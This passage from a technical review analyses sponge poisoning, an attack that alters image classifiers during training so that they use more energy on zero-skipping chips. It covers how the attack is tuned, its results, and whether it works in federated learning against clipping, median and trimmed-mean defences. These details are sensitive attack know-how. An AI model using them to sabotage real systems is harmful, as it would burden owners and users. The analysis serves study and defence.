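With the smallest σ, the count is almost exact but nearly useless for training. The slope at 0.01 is 250,000 times smaller than with σ at 0.0001, so photograph A would hardly change the neuron's constant, and the neuron would still not fire on photograph B. Only activations of around 0.00001 would get a significant push, and few neurons will be in that narrow range at any moment. The push on those few is very strong, because the peak slope grows in proportion to 1/√σ.

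Cinà and colleagues' measurements fit this. With λ fixed at 1, relatively small values of σ raised the energy ratio while hardly changing accuracy, but extremely small values made the attack less effective. They attribute this to the function no longer being smooth enough to optimise. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, whose substitute has a sharpness setting instead of σ, likewise warns that too much sharpness may make the gradient less stable.

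With a large σ, the attack fails for a different reason. When a² is much smaller than σ, the score is approximately a²/σ, so the smooth count behaves like the sum of squares multiplied by a constant. At σ = 0.1, the slope is 0.82 for the activation of 0.5 and 0.20 for the activation of 0.01, so training mostly increases the activation of a neuron that already fires. Cinà and colleagues found that high values of σ gave a smaller increase in energy. The smooth count approaches the exact count as σ shrinks and behaves more like the squared ℓ2 norm as σ grows, and the attack needs a value in between.

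The best value depends on the task. The attack's developers chose 0.0001 or 0.00001 for CIFAR10 and the traffic signs, and 0.000001 for the faces. Methods that approximate the ℓ0 norm are known to be hard to tune. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* mentions researchers who found one such method so hard to tune that they could not apply it to a different network.

### An estimate that is always too low

Cinà and colleagues say that the smooth count provides an unbiased estimate of the ℓ0 norm. This is a mistake. An unbiased estimate may be too high on one occasion and too low on another, but it is right on average. For a neuron that fires, the smooth count falls short of 1 by

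1 − a² / (a² + σ) = σ / (a² + σ)

This is positive for every activation, so the smooth count is always below the number of firing neurons, unless none fires, in which case both are zero. In the example the shortfall is 0.50, nearly all of it from the activation of 0.01.

This formula contains nothing random, so averaging can't help. By contrast, *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that multiplies each weight by a random gate, which has some probability of being exactly 0. The method then computes the exact expected number of non-zero weights from the gates' probability distribution, and training can adjust those probabilities smoothly.

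The mistake does little damage to the attack, which uses E only to find a direction in which to move the weights. The reported energy figures come from a simulator, not from E. The mistake would matter to an owner who used E to check a delivered model, because a weak activation takes as much energy to multiply as a strong one but adds less to E. Counting the non-zero activations directly is easier and more accurate.

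Weak activations may also make the attack less effective on real hardware, because rounding could turn some of them back into zeros. Many chips store activations in 8 bits, which allows only 256 different values. If those values are evenly spaced from 0 to 10, the gap between neighbours is about 0.04, so an activation of 0.01 rounds to 0 and the chip could skip it. Training does little to strengthen such activations. With σ at 0.000001, an activation of 0.003 already scores 0.9, so making it larger adds little to the score.

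### Choosing λ

The attack weight λ sets how much accuracy can be lost in exchange for higher energy use. With λ at 1, a change to the network's weights that raises the loss on a poisoned image by 0.01 improves the objective if it raises the rescaled E by more than 0.01. With λ at 10, E only has to rise by just over 0.001, so the model loses more accuracy for each additional firing neuron.

Cinà and colleagues confirmed that larger values of λ produced models that used more energy, and that accuracy held up well until λ became too large. Very high values also made the loss on held-out images unstable during training.

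They describe the attack as adaptive because the trainer can choose λ to suit the owner's requirements. If the owner demands high accuracy or limits energy use, the trainer lowers λ until the model passes. Because L and E trade off, the trainer can deliver a model just inside the limit. One proposed repair reverses the sign in front of λ, so that training reduces the number of firing neurons.

Raising p increases energy use less than the objective implies. The energy term sums E over the poisoned images only, so its total weight depends on p multiplied by λ, and tripling p should have roughly the same effect as tripling λ. On CIFAR10 with ResNet-18 and p at 5%, raising λ from 1 to 2.5 increased the energy ratio from 0.847 to 0.915, whereas keeping λ at 1 and raising p to 15% gave a ratio of 0.840. Cinà and colleagues present the small influence of p as a strength of the attack, since it suggests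 that a few updates are enough.

It might instead result from how the program handles batches. The poisoned images are scattered at random through batches of 512, so practically every batch contains some at either value of p. Suppose the program averages E over the poisoned images in each batch, whereas the formula sums it. Every batch would then carry the energy term at full strength, whether it contained 26 poisoned images or 77. Changing p would change how many images the attacker used but have almost no effect on how much of the training the attacker influenced. This is only a guess, but some explanation is needed because the formula as written predicts a clear effect.

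### Why accuracy sometimes rises

Interfering with training often lowers accuracy, but on the face dataset, with λ at 1 and p at 5%, VGG16's accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.802. The test set has almost 20,000 images, so this gain of three percentage points is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images, though it could still reflect chance variation between training runs.

Weight decay makes weights smaller, and the energy term makes more neurons fire. Cinà and colleagues conjecture that the two together might lead training to a solution that relies on many neurons with small weights rather than a few with large ones. Such a model would respond more smoothly to changes in the image and so do better on new images. They suggest that a similar term could help honest trainers use a model's full capacity without overfitting.

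The idea is plausible, but it rests on an account of weight decay that researchers dispute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) write in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* that the reasons for weight decay's benefit "are poorly understood". They identify three mechanisms, and which one operates depends on the training method and the architecture.

The failed test of the ℓ2 norm gives another reason for caution. On CIFAR10, VGG16 had an accuracy of 0.880 when clean and 0.892 when poisoned with the smooth count at p = 15%. It also reached 0.892 when poisoned with the ℓ2 norm at the same p, but its energy use fell. That makes it unlikely that more neurons were firing, so something else probably improved the accuracy. The same comparison isn't possible on the faces, because the ℓ2 norm ruined VGG16's accuracy there. Comparing the size of the weights in clean and poisoned models would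 test the conjecture more directly, since it predicts smaller weights in the poisoned ones.

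## How the energy cost is measured, and what the first experiments found

Cinà and colleagues tested their poisoned models on a software simulator of a zero-skipping chip, which Shumailov and colleagues had written for their work on sponge examples. All the energy figures are therefore calculated rather than measured on a physical chip. The published code, *sponge poisoning energy latency attack*, includes scripts that compute energy statistics and count the firing neurons in each layer.

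### Two ratios from a simulator

The simulator estimates how much energy a chip would use to run a given model on a given image. It does this once for a chip that skips multiplications by zero and once for a chip that performs all of them. Cinà and colleagues use these estimates to calculate two numbers:

energy ratio = energy with zero-skipping / energy without zero-skipping

energy increase = poisoned model's energy / clean model's energy, both with zero-skipping

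Suppose a model performs 1,000 multiplications per image, each using one unit of energy, and 400 of them involve a zero activation. A zero-skipping chip uses 600 units instead of 1,000, so the energy ratio is 0.6. If poisoning leaves only 100 of these multiplications with a zero activation, the chip uses 900 units and the ratio rises to 0.9. The energy increase is 900/600 = 1.5, so the poisoned model uses 50% more energy than the clean one.

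Without zero-skipping, both models use 1,000 units, because they have the same architecture and so perform the same multiplications. The energy increase is therefore the poisoned model's ratio divided by the clean model's. The poisoned ratio cannot exceed 1, which gives an upper bound:

energy increase ≤ 1 / clean energy ratio

In the example, the bound is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The attack can only remove energy savings that the chip gets from zero activations, so a model with a clean ratio of 0.95 can use at most 5.3% more energy after poisoning, and a model with no zero activations cannot use any more.

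The size of the energy increase thus depends partly on how sparse the clean model was. To compare attacks on different models, it helps to calculate what share of the saving the attack destroyed:

(poisoned ratio − clean ratio) / (1 − clean ratio)

In the example this is 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

### What the ratios leave out

A ratio of 1 means that zero-skipping has no effect. Cinà and colleagues interpret it as meaning that the accelerator has no effect, but accelerators also save energy in other ways. Cinà and colleagues mention that Eyeriss cut energy use tenfold compared with conventional graphics processors. If a chip used a tenth as much energy as a graphics processor on a clean model, and poisoning raised the chip's energy use by a factor of 1.6, the chip would still use only 16% as much energy as the graphics processor. The claim in their 2023 abstract that the attack can almost completely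 cancel the effect of hardware accelerators is therefore too strong.

The ratios also don't show how much energy a model uses in absolute terms. On the face images, clean VGG16 has a lower energy ratio than clean ResNet18 (0.627 against 0.673), but for a photograph 224 pixels square, VGG16 needs about 20 billion operations and ResNet18 about 2 billion. Choosing VGG16 over ResNet18 would probably increase energy use far more than an attacker could by poisoning either model.

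The energy ratio also differs from the share of neurons that fire, so a ratio of 0.749 doesn't mean that 74.9% of the activations are non-zero. In Shumailov and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, the best sponge examples made about 15% more neurons fire after ReLU, but simulated energy rose by only 3%, presumably because much of the simulated chip's energy use did not depend on those activations.

### Two networks and three sets of images

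Cinà and colleagues trained ResNet18, which has about 11 million parameters, and VGG16, which has about 138 million. They trained each on three sets of images:

- CIFAR10, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square.
- GTSRB, with 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images of German traffic signs. There are 43 kinds of sign, and the researchers scaled the images to 32 pixels square.
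- CelebA, with 162,770 training images and 19,962 test images of celebrities' faces, scaled to 64 pixels square. The eight classes are the possible combinations of three yes-or-no labels: heavy makeup, mouth slightly open, and smiling.

Training ran for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a step size that started at 0.1 and was repeatedly multiplied by 0.95. Some classes in GTSRB and CelebA have many more images than others, and the researchers expected this to make it harder to raise energy use while keeping accuracy high.

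For each network and dataset, the researchers chose the values of λ and σ that gave the largest energy increase on the 100 validation images while keeping accuracy close to the clean model's.

A hundred images are too few to measure accuracy precisely. For a model that is right 92% of the time, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points. Energy is easier to estimate from a small sample because the share of zero activations varies little between images. The researchers got nearly the same pattern with the same settings on the full test sets, so the small validation set does not seem to have distorted the results.

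A bigger weakness is that the tables give one result per configuration and don't show how much it would vary if the training were repeated. Accuracy differences of about a percentage point could come from the random starting weights. Most of the energy differences are large enough that the starting weights are unlikely to explain them.

### How much energy the poisoned models used

Cinà and colleagues posted five versions of the paper between March 2022 and April 2025, and the journal *Information Sciences* published it in 2025. The results below come from the March 2023 version, so exact figures are worth checking against the journal version. They are for the stronger attack weights and a poisoned share of 15%. At 5%, every energy increase was within 0.02 of the one shown. The two columns before accuracy are derived from the energy ratios.

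| Model and images | λ | Clean ratio | Poisoned ratio | Energy increase | Largest possible increase | Saving destroyed | Accuracy, clean to poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 2.5 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 1.231 | 1.335 | 69% | 0.923 to 0.909 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 2.5 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 1.296 | 1.451 | 66% | 0.880 to 0.879 |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | 5 | 0.767 | 0.967 | 1.261 | 1.304 | 86% | 0.947 to 0.929 |
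| VGG16, GTSRB | 10 | 0.708 | 0.956 | 1.349 | 1.412 | 85% | 0.933 to 0.932 |
| ResNet18, CelebA | 2.5 | 0.673 | 0.978 | 1.456 | 1.486 | 93% | 0.762 to 0.781 |
| VGG16, CelebA | 2.5 | 0.627 | 0.984 | 1.568 | 1.595 | 96% | 0.771 to 0.797 |

The poisoned models used between 23% and 57% more energy than the clean ones. Shumailov and colleagues' sponge examples raised the energy use of image classifiers by at most about 3% in the same simulator. The networks and images were not all the same, but the gap is large enough to suggest that changing a model's weights raises energy use much more than changing its input images.

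The loss of accuracy was small. ResNet18 made 770 mistakes on the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images when clean and 910 when poisoned, so both versions would have met a 90% accuracy requirement. VGG16 lost only 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR10 and on the traffic signs, and both networks became more accurate on the faces.

With λ at 1, the poisoned ResNet18 had an accuracy of 0.953 on the traffic signs, slightly above the clean model's, and used 12.4% more energy. Raising λ to 5 increased the extra energy use to 26.1% but lowered accuracy to 0.929.

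Even with λ at 1, every poisoned model had a higher energy ratio than every clean model. The lowest ratio among the poisoned models was 0.811, and the highest among the clean models was 0.767.

Cinà and colleagues say the attack raises energy use on every test image, but they report only one energy ratio per model, which seems to be an average over the test images. If so, it limits how many images the attack could have failed to affect. No image can have a ratio above 1, so if VGG16 averages 0.984 on the faces, at most about 4% of the images can have a ratio as low as 0.627, the clean model's average. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the same calculation allows up to 31%. The true figures are probably much lower, since clean networks' sparsity varies little between images. A histogram of energy per image would show whether they are.

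### Are large networks more vulnerable?

The attack removed a similar share of the energy saved by skipping zeros in ResNet18 and VGG16: 69% and 66% on CIFAR10, 86% and 85% on the traffic signs, and 93% and 96% on the faces. Cinà and colleagues write that the attack works especially well on large models such as VGG16, which had the highest energy increases, but VGG16's increases were larger mainly because its clean version had more zeros.

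The weaker attack gives much the same result. With λ at 1 and a poisoned share of 15%, it eliminated 36% of ResNet18's saving and 39% of VGG16's on CIFAR10, 41% and 37% on the traffic signs, and 84% and 90% on the faces. It is hard to draw a conclusion about size from only two networks, which also differ in design.

### Why the faces gave the largest increases

The researchers expected the uneven classes in CelebA to make the attack harder, but the attack was most effective on that dataset. They suggest that larger inputs may strengthen the attack, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of image size.

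The face images produce about four times as many activations as the smaller images, and dividing the energy objective by the number of parameters does not correct for this. Setting λ to 1 on the faces is therefore roughly like setting it to 4 on the smaller images. On ResNet18, the attack destroyed 84% of the energy saving on the faces with λ at 1 and 86% on the traffic signs with λ at 5, roughly as expected if the effective attack weight explained most of the difference between the datasets.

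Over 100 passes, the CelebA face models also received about four times as many updates as the GTSRB models, because with batches of 512, one pass takes 318 batches on CelebA and 77 on GTSRB. The smoothing constant was 0.000001 for the faces and 0.0001 or 0.00001 for the other images. A fair test of image size would train the same network on small and large versions of the same photographs, with the effective attack weight and the other settings held fixed.

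The small σ also makes the face results less certain to carry over to a real chip, because it rewards very weak activations. A chip that stores activations in 8 bits might round these to zero and skip them, so the 96% figure could be too high for that chip. Measuring the size of the new activations, or rounding them before running the simulator, would show how much this matters.

### Which layers change

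Cinà and colleagues compared the share of firing neurons in each layer of the clean and poisoned models. The outputs of the convolutional layers were almost all non-zero in both, because a convolution adds up many positive and negative products and the sum is rarely exactly zero. Poisoning raised the share of firing neurons after ReLU and max pooling. In VGG16, it reached 100% after some ReLU layers.

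The convolutions still use most of the extra energy. A ReLU layer performs no multiplications, but its output usually becomes the input to a convolution, where the chip can skip a multiplication only if the input value is zero. On CIFAR10, the share of non-zero activations after ResNet18's first ReLU rose from about 50% to 90%. A convolution that takes those activations as input then performs 1.8 times as many multiplications, even though the share of non-zero values in its own output has hardly changed.

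The researchers conclude that ReLU and max pooling are more vulnerable to the attack because both take a maximum. But the change in max pooling may only be a side effect of the attack on ReLU, since fewer pooled values can be zero when more neurons fire after ReLU. Replacing max pooling with average pooling could test whether pooling has any effect of its own.

On CIFAR10, the early ReLU layers of ResNet18 changed more than the late ones. The share of firing neurons rose by about 40 percentage points after the first ReLU and by only 10 after the last. One likely reason is that the early layers have more neurons. Each new stage of ResNet18 halves the width and height of the feature maps and doubles the number of channels, so it has half as many activations as the stage before. The energy objective weights every activation equally, so changing the early layers can improve it more. The last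 layers may also be harder to change without causing misclassifications, because they feed directly into the classification.

This pattern did not appear on the face images, where the attack strongly affected all the ReLU layers. Cinà and colleagues take this as another sign that larger inputs help the attacker. A stronger effective attack weight would also explain it, because once nearly every neuron in the early layers fires, the objective can increase further only if more neurons fire in the later layers.

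### The missing latency measurements

Cinà and colleagues state in the abstract of their March 2023 text that the attack increases both energy consumption and latency, but they measure only accuracy and energy in their experiments. They infer the increase in latency from the extra operations and from the possibility that a hotter chip will slow itself down. The abstract of the 2025 journal version says, slightly more cautiously, that the attack "aims to worsen" energy consumption and latency, but it does not give a latency figure either.

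Energy increases can't simply be converted into delays. A chip like Eyeriss saves energy but not time when a value is zero, so a poisoned model could use 57% more energy on it without taking longer to run, unless the chip overheated.

Cnvlutin saves time by skipping zeros, and its average speed-up of 1.37 times gives a rough idea of how much an attacker could slow a model down. If poisoning removed every zero, a model that took 20 milliseconds per image would take about 27. The speed-ups that Albericio and colleagues found on individual networks suggest a worst-case slowdown of between 24% and 55%. Those networks differed from Cinà and colleagues' models and ran on larger photographs, so the slowdown for Cinà and colleagues' models could be higher or lower.

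Some direct evidence of delay comes from sponge examples. Schneier on Security's *Attacking the Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) quotes Shumailov and colleagues' abstract, which reports that latency also rose on vision tasks, though less than on language tasks. Because those tests changed the images, not the model's weights, they do not show how much poisoning would slow a model. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* first calculates the same energy metrics on a PC and then tests poisoned models on mobile processors.

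## Does control of a few updates carry over to federated learning?

Cinà and colleagues conclude that sponge poisoning suits federated learning because an attacker there can usually compromise only a few participants. They don't test this directly in their March 2023 text, where they trained every model centrally. They mention no federated experiment in the abstract of the 2025 journal version either.

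Cinà and colleagues also changed their description of the attacker. In the March 2022 abstract, they wrote that the attacker needs only a few poisoning samples. By March 2023 they had changed this to a few model updates, and the new wording has remained in use. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the attack as needing 5 to 15% of updates.

Getting from the central experiments to a federated attack takes five premises:

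1. In central training, it is enough to apply the energy objective to a small share p of the samples.
2. A malicious client's share of the server's average is comparable to p.
3. Averaging the client's update with honest ones preserves its effect.
4. The server does not filter the update out.
5. The effect survives later rounds in which the attacker takes no part.

Cinà and colleagues tested only the claim about central training, and even that result is harder to interpret than it looks.

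### What 5% means in a federation

If 20 hospitals train a model together, one dishonest hospital is 5% of the clients. In the FLaaS trial, which ran on about 140 people's phones, 5% would have been seven phones. In a federation of a million phones, it would be 50,000, which is few only relative to the total. Many servers also give more weight to clients with more data, so 5% of the clients can contribute more or less than 5% of the average.

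Because the server selects clients at random, the attacker's influence varies from round to round. If 5 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 per round, about 58% of rounds will include no malicious client. In the other 42%, malicious clients will make up at least a tenth of the average. The attacker's influence is much steadier in centralized training, because practically every batch contains some poisoned images.

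### One client in twenty

In the case most favourable to the attacker, all clients have similar data, each computes a single gradient, and the server takes a plain mean. A share p of the clients subtract λ times the gradient of E from the gradient of their loss. The average is

(1 − p)∇L + p(∇L − λ∇E) = ∇L − pλ∇E

Central training on the objective as Cinà and colleagues write it gives the same average gradient. If the energy term applies to a share p of the images in a batch and the program divides the whole sum by the batch size, that gradient is ∇L − pλ∇E.

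Suppose one of 20 clients is malicious, and a weight of 0.5 has a loss gradient of 2 and a gradient of E of 3. With λ at 1, the malicious client returns 2 − 3 = −1 and the other 19 return 2. The mean is 37/20 = 1.85, which equals 2 − 0.05 × 3. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.315, compared with 0.3 if all clients were honest. Some servers multiply the average update by a global learning rate, as in the formula in *Supplementary Material for Sibai*, but this scales the honest and malicious parts equally.

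So the claim holds in this simple case. One client in 20 influences the weights exactly as much as 5% of the samples would in central training. The effect of that influence is a separate question, and Cinà and colleagues' own results raise a problem there.

### Why tripling the share changed so little

A larger product p × λ doesn't always raise energy use, although the formula implies it should. The table lists the products for ResNet18 on CIFAR10.

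| λ | p | p × λ | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | none | 0 | 0.749 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.847 |
| 2.5 | 5% | 0.125 | 0.915 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.840 |
| 2.5 | 15% | 0.375 | 0.922 |

The model with a product of 0.15 has a lower energy ratio than the model with 0.125, and a slightly lower one than the model with 0.05. The same reversal occurs with VGG16 on CIFAR10 and with both networks on the face images. The traffic-sign results don't show this conflict with the formula, but only because the stronger attack there used a λ so much larger that its products were larger too.

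One possible explanation is saturation. Once nearly every neuron fires, a stronger attack can activate few more. This is plausible for the faces, where all the poisoned ratios were between 0.947 and 0.984. It doesn't explain the result for ResNet18 on CIFAR10, where raising λ still lifted the ratio from 0.847 to 0.915.

Variation between training runs could also hide the effect that the formula predicts, but only if the energy ratio varied by around 0.07 from run to run. Their results include 12 pairs of models that differ only in whether p was 5% or 15%, and the energy ratio never differed by more than 0.012 within a pair. If repeated runs varied by 0.07, at least a few of those pairs should have been much further apart.

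Updating the weights after every image, as the pseudocode does, might also matter, because each poisoned image then causes a full-strength sponge step that isn't averaged with clean ones. If clean steps barely undo a sponge step, it may make little difference whether 19 of them follow it or only 6. But when steps are small, taking them one after another has almost the same effect as averaging them, so p should matter again. The step size in these experiments shrank from 0.1 to about 0.0006 by the last pass through the data. The actual program also worked in batches, so the pseudocode doesn't describe it exactly.

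The best explanation is the guess from the discussion of λ above, that the program averages E over only the poisoned images in each batch. The pull would then be λ∇E regardless of p, so the two models with λ = 1 should come out about the same (0.847 and 0.840), as should the two with λ = 2.5 (0.915 and 0.922). All 12 pairs fit this pattern.

It is still unclear whether control of a few updates carries over to federated learning. In the published code, *sponge poisoning energy latency attack*, an option called "budget" sets p, but it is unclear from the instructions whether this option selects individual images or whole batches, or how the program averages E. The code takes its data manager from an earlier project on poisoning training images, which hints that the option selects individual images.

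If the guess is right, an attacker in the central experiments computed E on only 5% of the images but had full influence over every step. In federated learning, one client in 20 has a twentieth of that influence. With λ at 1, its effect on the average would match central training with λ at 0.05, and the lowest value that Cinà and colleagues tried was 0.1. Their results at p = 5% would therefore be evidence about an attacker who controls the whole training program, and would show little about one with 5% of the influence.

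A malicious client controls its own loss, so it can choose a larger λ. But a larger λ also makes its update larger or more unusual, which is a disadvantage if the server limits the size of updates or compares them. A small experiment could settle whether the attack carries over to federated learning by splitting CIFAR10 between 20 simulated clients, making one of them malicious, and measuring the energy ratio of the global model with the existing simulator.

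### Several local steps before each average

Federated clients usually take many gradient steps before they return an update. If these steps move the weights only slightly, the result is close to the single-step case. Over T steps of size α, an honest client moves by about −αT∇L and the malicious one by about −αT(∇L − λ∇E), so the average again multiplies the energy gradient ∇E by pλ. The approximation gets worse as the clients' models drift apart, because they then compute their gradients at different weights.

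Averaging can also cancel the attack's effect, because energy use depends on whether a neuron fires, not on how far its weights have moved. Suppose a neuron is silent on some photograph because its sum is −0.02. The malicious client trains its copy until the sum is 0.03. The neuron now fires on that copy, and the smooth count gives it a score of 0.9 (with σ at 0.0001), so the energy term barely raises the sum any further. If the neuron's sum changed only through its constant and the 19 honest clients left it alone, averaging would raise the sum by a twentieth of 0.05, to −0.0175. The neuron would still be silent in the global model, and the chip would save as much energy as before.

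The client can try again in the next round. If it takes part in every round and always trains until the sum is 0.03, the neuron starts to fire in the global model after ten rounds, assuming that the honest clients' training does not lower the sum. When the sum is near zero, the malicious client adds only about 0.0015 per round, so if honest training lowers the sum by more than that each round, the neuron never fires.

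Averaging can therefore eliminate the effect on some neurons and leave it intact on others, depending on how much those neurons affect the honest clients' training loss. Neurons that contribute little to accuracy are the easiest for the attacker to change, which is also why poisoned models stay accurate in central training. Experiments with central training give some evidence that there are many such neurons, since they made most neurons fire with little loss of accuracy.

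Rounds without the attacker may also undo some of the effect. If the server picks 10 clients out of 100 each round, a client waits ten rounds on average to be picked. If each honest round undid 10% of the remaining effect, about 35% would be left after that wait. Cinà and colleagues found that repairing a poisoned model took long fine-tuning even when they reversed the sign of the energy term, which suggests that honest rounds might undo the effect slowly. But they had poisoned those models over a full course of centralized training, and a model that one client had pushed over the threshold might revert more easily.

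### EvoWeight, a test with real clients and a real chip

The closest published experiment is EvoWeight, which Akram, Meyers and colleagues presented in 2025. Meyers (2026) reprints the full account in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*. The victims run their models on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. The clients train together under differential privacy, which adds random noise to what they share to limit what anyone can infer about one client's data.

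In EvoWeight, the attacker is a free-rider, a client that receives the shared model without doing its part of the training. The attacker makes copies of the model with some weights altered, discards any whose accuracy falls below 80%, and combines the layers that do best. This search needs no gradients and has no energy objective, so EvoWeight differs from the attack Cinà and colleagues describe. Gu and colleagues class it as weight tampering.

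The model is a small network with three convolutional and three linear layers. It sorts heartbeats into five types with 81.65% accuracy, and its weights and activations are all either 0 or 1. The attack changes some of its 16,711 zero weights to 1. Meyers calls these weights "firing neurons", but they are not neurons with non-zero activations.

The extra energy also has a different source, which doesn't involve zero-skipping. Binary chips replace multiplication with a comparison, then count how many pairs of bits match. According to Meyers, more matches mean more bits switching in the adders and registers, which raises α, the active share of the circuit, in the power equation given earlier. Turning a weight from 0 to 1 creates a match only where the activation is 1 and destroys one where it is 0, so the attack probably depends on which activation is more common.

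The most effective of 16 ways of choosing weights changed 1,122 of the zeros, or 6.7%. Peak power rose by 17.41% and mean power by 16.0%, while accuracy fell by 1.06%. Inference time rose by 2.31%, total running time by 4.99%, and throughput fell by 4.75%. The last two are the same finding, because a job that takes 4.99% longer has 4.75% less throughput. Energy is mean power multiplied by time, so it rose by roughly 19% using inference time or 22% using total running time. The power readings came from a resistor on the power supply and include what the whole board draws when idle, so the accelerator's own consumption probably rose by a larger percentage.

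None of these figures comes from federated learning; the researchers loaded the altered weights directly onto the board. In his doctoral thesis, *Cardio-AI-ReAccel*, Akram presents the 17.41% as what an attacker can achieve in a federated system "without degrading the accuracy of the model", which overstates the result on both the federated setting and the accuracy. He also describes changing weights on a deployed chip to help its owner, which raised accuracy to 85%. That makes it a little more believable that one can change many of this network's weights without ruining it.

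The federated test covered five setups, each run for ten rounds. One had two users, including one free-rider, and the other four had five users, with one, two, three or four free-riders. The free-riders submitted the same altered weights in every round, and both the server and the users fine-tuned the model. The researchers then measured peak power on an honest user's board and compared it with the peak in a federation of only honest users.

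Peak power rose in almost every round. The largest increase was 15.4%, in the fourth round of the two-user arrangement, where the free-rider made up half of the federation. Of the other increases that Meyers labels on his chart, one was 10.0% and the rest were between 0.6% and 4.5%. The smallest malicious share in any arrangement was 20%, four times the 5% in Cinà and colleagues' experiments, so EvoWeight can't show that a few updates are enough.

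The comparison also doesn't show what caused the smaller increases. A free-rider both submits altered weights and withholds honest training, and differential privacy adds noise. An increase of 2% might come from the choice of weights, or any disturbance of that size might produce it. A control in which the free-rider changed the same number of zeros, chosen at random, would separate these explanations. Meyers reports no repeated runs, and for the federated rounds he gives power but not accuracy, so it is unclear whether the global model still worked with four free-riders out of five.

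He does not give the aggregation formula either, which matters more than usual for a binary network. Suppose the server averages the bits and rounds the result. If one user in five changes a weight from 0 to 1, the average is 0.2, which rounds back to 0, and the change is lost. If three in five do, the average is 0.6, which rounds to 1, and the change survives. Training programs for binary networks often keep a decimal number behind each bit, and if the server averaged those instead, a minority could sometimes flip a bit. How to interpret the federated results therefore depends on which values the server averages.

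On the evidence so far, honest training weakens the EvoWeight attack over time. The effect shrank in later rounds even though the free-riders kept submitting their altered weights. Meyers attributes this to those weights staying fixed while the rest of the model evolved. He expects that an attacker who adapted would do better, but he did not test this.

### What an aggregation rule does to a minority

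A plain mean is easy to manipulate because it doesn't limit any one client's influence. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one Byzantine client, meaning a client that may return anything. In a mean of 20 clients, a client that raises its value by 20 units raises the mean by one unit, and it could just as easily add 2,000 units and raise the mean by 100.

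Other aggregation rules limit a malicious client's influence. Suppose a weight in the global model is 0.25, four honest clients return 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.32, and a malicious client returns 0.60. The honest clients' values average 0.298.

| Aggregation rule | What the server does | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Averages all five values | 0.358 |
| Norm clipping, with a limit of 0.07 | Shrinks any larger change to 0.07, then averages | 0.302 |
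| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value | 0.300 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values, averages the rest | 0.303 |

Norm clipping normally limits the length of a client's whole update. The server computes this length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights, and scales the update down if the length exceeds a limit C. One client in 20 can then shift the average by at most C/20 per round, whatever its goal. This only slows an attacker down, because small shifts in the same direction can add up over many rounds unless honest clients' training cancels them.

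Clipping can also reduce accuracy. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, reports that SparseFed, a defence by Panda and colleagues, lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 from 90% to 87% with no attack under way. SparseFed clips every client's update, and the server then applies only the largest entries of the combined update. Some of the loss presumably comes from discarding the small entries rather than from clipping. Discarding them might itself hinder sponge poisoning if the attack works through small changes to many neurons.

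The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes them as trying to suppress outliers. Both need a majority of users to be honest. In the EvoWeight arrangements with three or four free-riders out of five users, the middle value would usually have come from a free-rider. With two users, the median equals the mean. A median could therefore have helped in only two of the five arrangements, those with one or two free-riders among five users.

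These rules also remove only unusual values. Honest clients with different data return different values, so a malicious value within that range still counts, or at least shifts which value is in the middle. The rules may also discard an honest contribution from a hospital with unusual patients.

The energy term mostly acts on neurons that barely fire, and it tends to raise their constants together. If honest clients' updates to those constants vary widely, a malicious increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. But the constants may have so little effect on accuracy that honest training barely changes them, in which case even a modest increase would stand out and the median would remove it. A few rounds of simulated training would be enough to find out, by comparing the spread of honest updates with the size of a poisoned one.

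There seem to be no published tests of clipping, the median or the trimmed mean against sponge poisoning. Meyers concludes that existing protections, including outlier detection, are not sufficient against EvoWeight, but the federated test he describes included only differential privacy and fine-tuning. That test may have involved some clipping, because differential privacy usually limits the size of each contribution so that noise can hide it, but Meyers mentions only the noise.

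### Defences that watch accuracy

Much research on malicious clients assumes that the attacker wants wrong answers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes backdoors from attacks that damage learning in general, and sponge poisoning fits neither category. This difference matters for defences that measure how well the model learns, but not for clipping or the median, which use only the numbers a client returns.

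*GuardFed* describes two methods in which the server evaluates each client's model on the server's own data. Like an owner's acceptance test, this evaluation misses sponge poisoning if it measures only accuracy. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* proposes a defence that doesn't inspect updates and, judging by its title, looks for deviations in the loss trend. Such a method would probably struggle to detect a client whose loss falls normally while more of its neurons fire.

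A server that already evaluates each client's model could count the non-zero activations in the same pass. It would need to hold representative images, but *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* warns that such images may resemble the clients' data closely enough to raise privacy concerns. Public photographs might work instead, because the share of zero activations varies little between images.

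Another option is to watch each client over time. FLDetector, which *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* also covers, predicts each client's next update and removes clients whose updates are inconsistent across rounds. A method like this should probably catch the EvoWeight free-riders, which sent identical weights ten times while the global model changed. Updates from a client that does train, but with a different loss, would be more consistent.

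### What secure aggregation hides

All of these defences except the loss-based one need access to individual clients' updates or models, which the server lacks in many federations. An update can reveal something about the data used to compute it, so clients often use secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates.

It works by adding random numbers that cancel out. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 2, 3 and 7. A and B privately agree on the number 10, A and C on 4, and B and C on 6. In each pair, one client adds the number and the other subtracts it:

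- A sends 2 + 10 + 4 = 16.
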